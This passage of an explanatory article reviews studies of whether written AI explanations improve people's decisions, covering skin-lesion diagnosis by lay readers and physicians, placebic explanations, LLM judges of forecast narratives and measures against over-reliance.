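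Overall accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but mistaking a melanoma for a mole is much more dangerous than the reverse. Most of the improvement from the classifier came from recognising harmless moles.

GPT-4V rarely invented features absent from the photograph. For one harmless but unusual mole that the classifier had labelled a melanoma, it pointed out that the two halves did not match. Dermatologists look for asymmetry when checking for melanoma, but harmless, unusual moles can have it too. When the classifier was right, even text explanations that dermatologists had judged poor raised readers' accuracy more than heatmaps or similar photographs did, so readers were evidently not responding only to the quality of the reasons.

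### Explanations written for a different case

"The model refused your loan because its assessment was unfavourable" is worded as a reason but gives no information about why. Psychologists call such reasons placebic, and Ellen Langer and colleagues studied their effect in 1978. If placebic text makes readers as confident as a real explanation does, their confidence does not come from the information in the explanation.

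Lukassen and colleagues ran a version of this test on language models. They trained a model to forecast the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turn the forecasts and SHAP scores into written explanations. The same two language models then acted as the readers and made 2,730 judgments in five experiments. No people took part, so the results are only weak evidence of how people would behave.

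The table compares accuracy with and without the explanations. Except where noted, the judges had the SHAP scores and the forecasting model's usual error in both conditions.

| Judge's task | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how a changed input affects the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
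| Estimate an error after seeing five earlier examples, with or without explanations | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the gains was statistically significant. In the placebo experiment, accuracy was 45.8% for a third group of judgments, made with an explanation written for a different week. That explanation contained specific claims that did not fit the forecast, and a careful reader could have noticed this.

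Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, makes the judges more confident. Their results support this only weakly. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with one for a different week. The increase for the mismatched explanation narrowly missed statistical significance, and in the first experiment even real explanations did not raise confidence significantly above its level with the SHAP scores and error figures.

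The drop from 30% to 15% is much stronger evidence. To create unreliable forecasts, the researchers changed the household's past electricity use so that cold weeks followed unusually low use and warm weeks followed unusually high use. The written explanations described the resulting SHAP scores as if nothing were wrong, and they made the judges more likely to call forecasts reliable, including those they should have rejected. An explanation that accurately describes how a model used absurd data can therefore make the prediction seem more sensible than the data alone would.

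### Doctors with and without experience

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Help from a second classifier, which was right about 79% of the time, raised that figure by 21.5 percentage points. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the gains for two of the formats for that help: 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with written explanations. The difference was not statistically significant, but the physicians who read explanations had a better sense of when they were right.

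*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the classifier was wrong. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas less experienced readers treat it as part of the evidence.

This may be true, but the task also limited how much wrong advice could hurt the physicians. Their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could fall by at most 11.5 points, whereas the lay participants started at about 70%. The physicians could also add the classifier's suggestion to their list without giving up their own. Many seem to have done so, because the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis rose by 43.5 points, twice as much as the share that ranked it first. The physicians also resisted a lot of good advice, since always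 putting the classifier's diagnosis first would have made them right about 79% of the time.

A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because they did the same task. Columbia DBMI reports that the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did. Other research suggests that experience protects only partly. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant choices in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse. In the trial on blood products, faculty responded to the clinical explanation at least as strongly as residents did.

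Xu and colleagues also had some participants make their own diagnosis before seeing the classifier's suggestion, while others saw it from the start. When the classifier was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. Columbia DBMI adds that physicians deferred particularly strongly when that initial suggestion came with a written explanation.

### When explanations improve decisions

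The lay participants who read about skin photographs made better decisions on average, but mainly because they followed a good classifier more often. A more useful explanation would help readers follow correct predictions without making them follow wrong ones. None of the experiments above compared reasons readers could verify with reasons they could not, but some results suggest the difference matters.

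In Bogani and colleagues' experiment on fraudulent emails, people who saw attributes such as "time pressure" corrected more of the model's mistakes than those who saw only its label. They could check the email for time pressure themselves. In the study by He and colleagues, the researchers did some of the checking for participants by scoring each explanation, and the scores made people better at judging whether an answer was correct. The physicians in the skin study could check the text against their medical knowledge, and their confidence became more accurate.

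To check a reason, a reader has to confirm that it is true of the case and then judge how strongly it supports the prediction. A lay reader could see in the photograph that the two halves of the mole did not match, but could not tell how strongly this pointed to melanoma, which depends on how often harmless moles are asymmetrical too. Similarly, the loan applicant can confirm that she made five credit inquiries, but not that people with five inquiries often default. Most people can do both with an email that demands immediate payment, because they can see the demand and know that it is suspicious.

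Telling people when to doubt a model may help them more than giving them further reasons to believe it. Marusich and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people made better decisions when they were told how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone. They also describe an experiment on questions from the American law school entrance test, in which a permanent reminder not to rely too much on a language model tended to improve how people used its answers. Other measures reduced over-reliance but made people slower.

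Lukassen and colleagues proposed displaying a warning about unusual data separately from the narrative, preferably before it, so that fluent text cannot obscure the problem. They also suggested requiring readers to think before they see the model's prediction, or giving them an argument against it. Researchers had tried such measures with other kinds of explanation but had not yet adopted them for narratives written from attribution scores.
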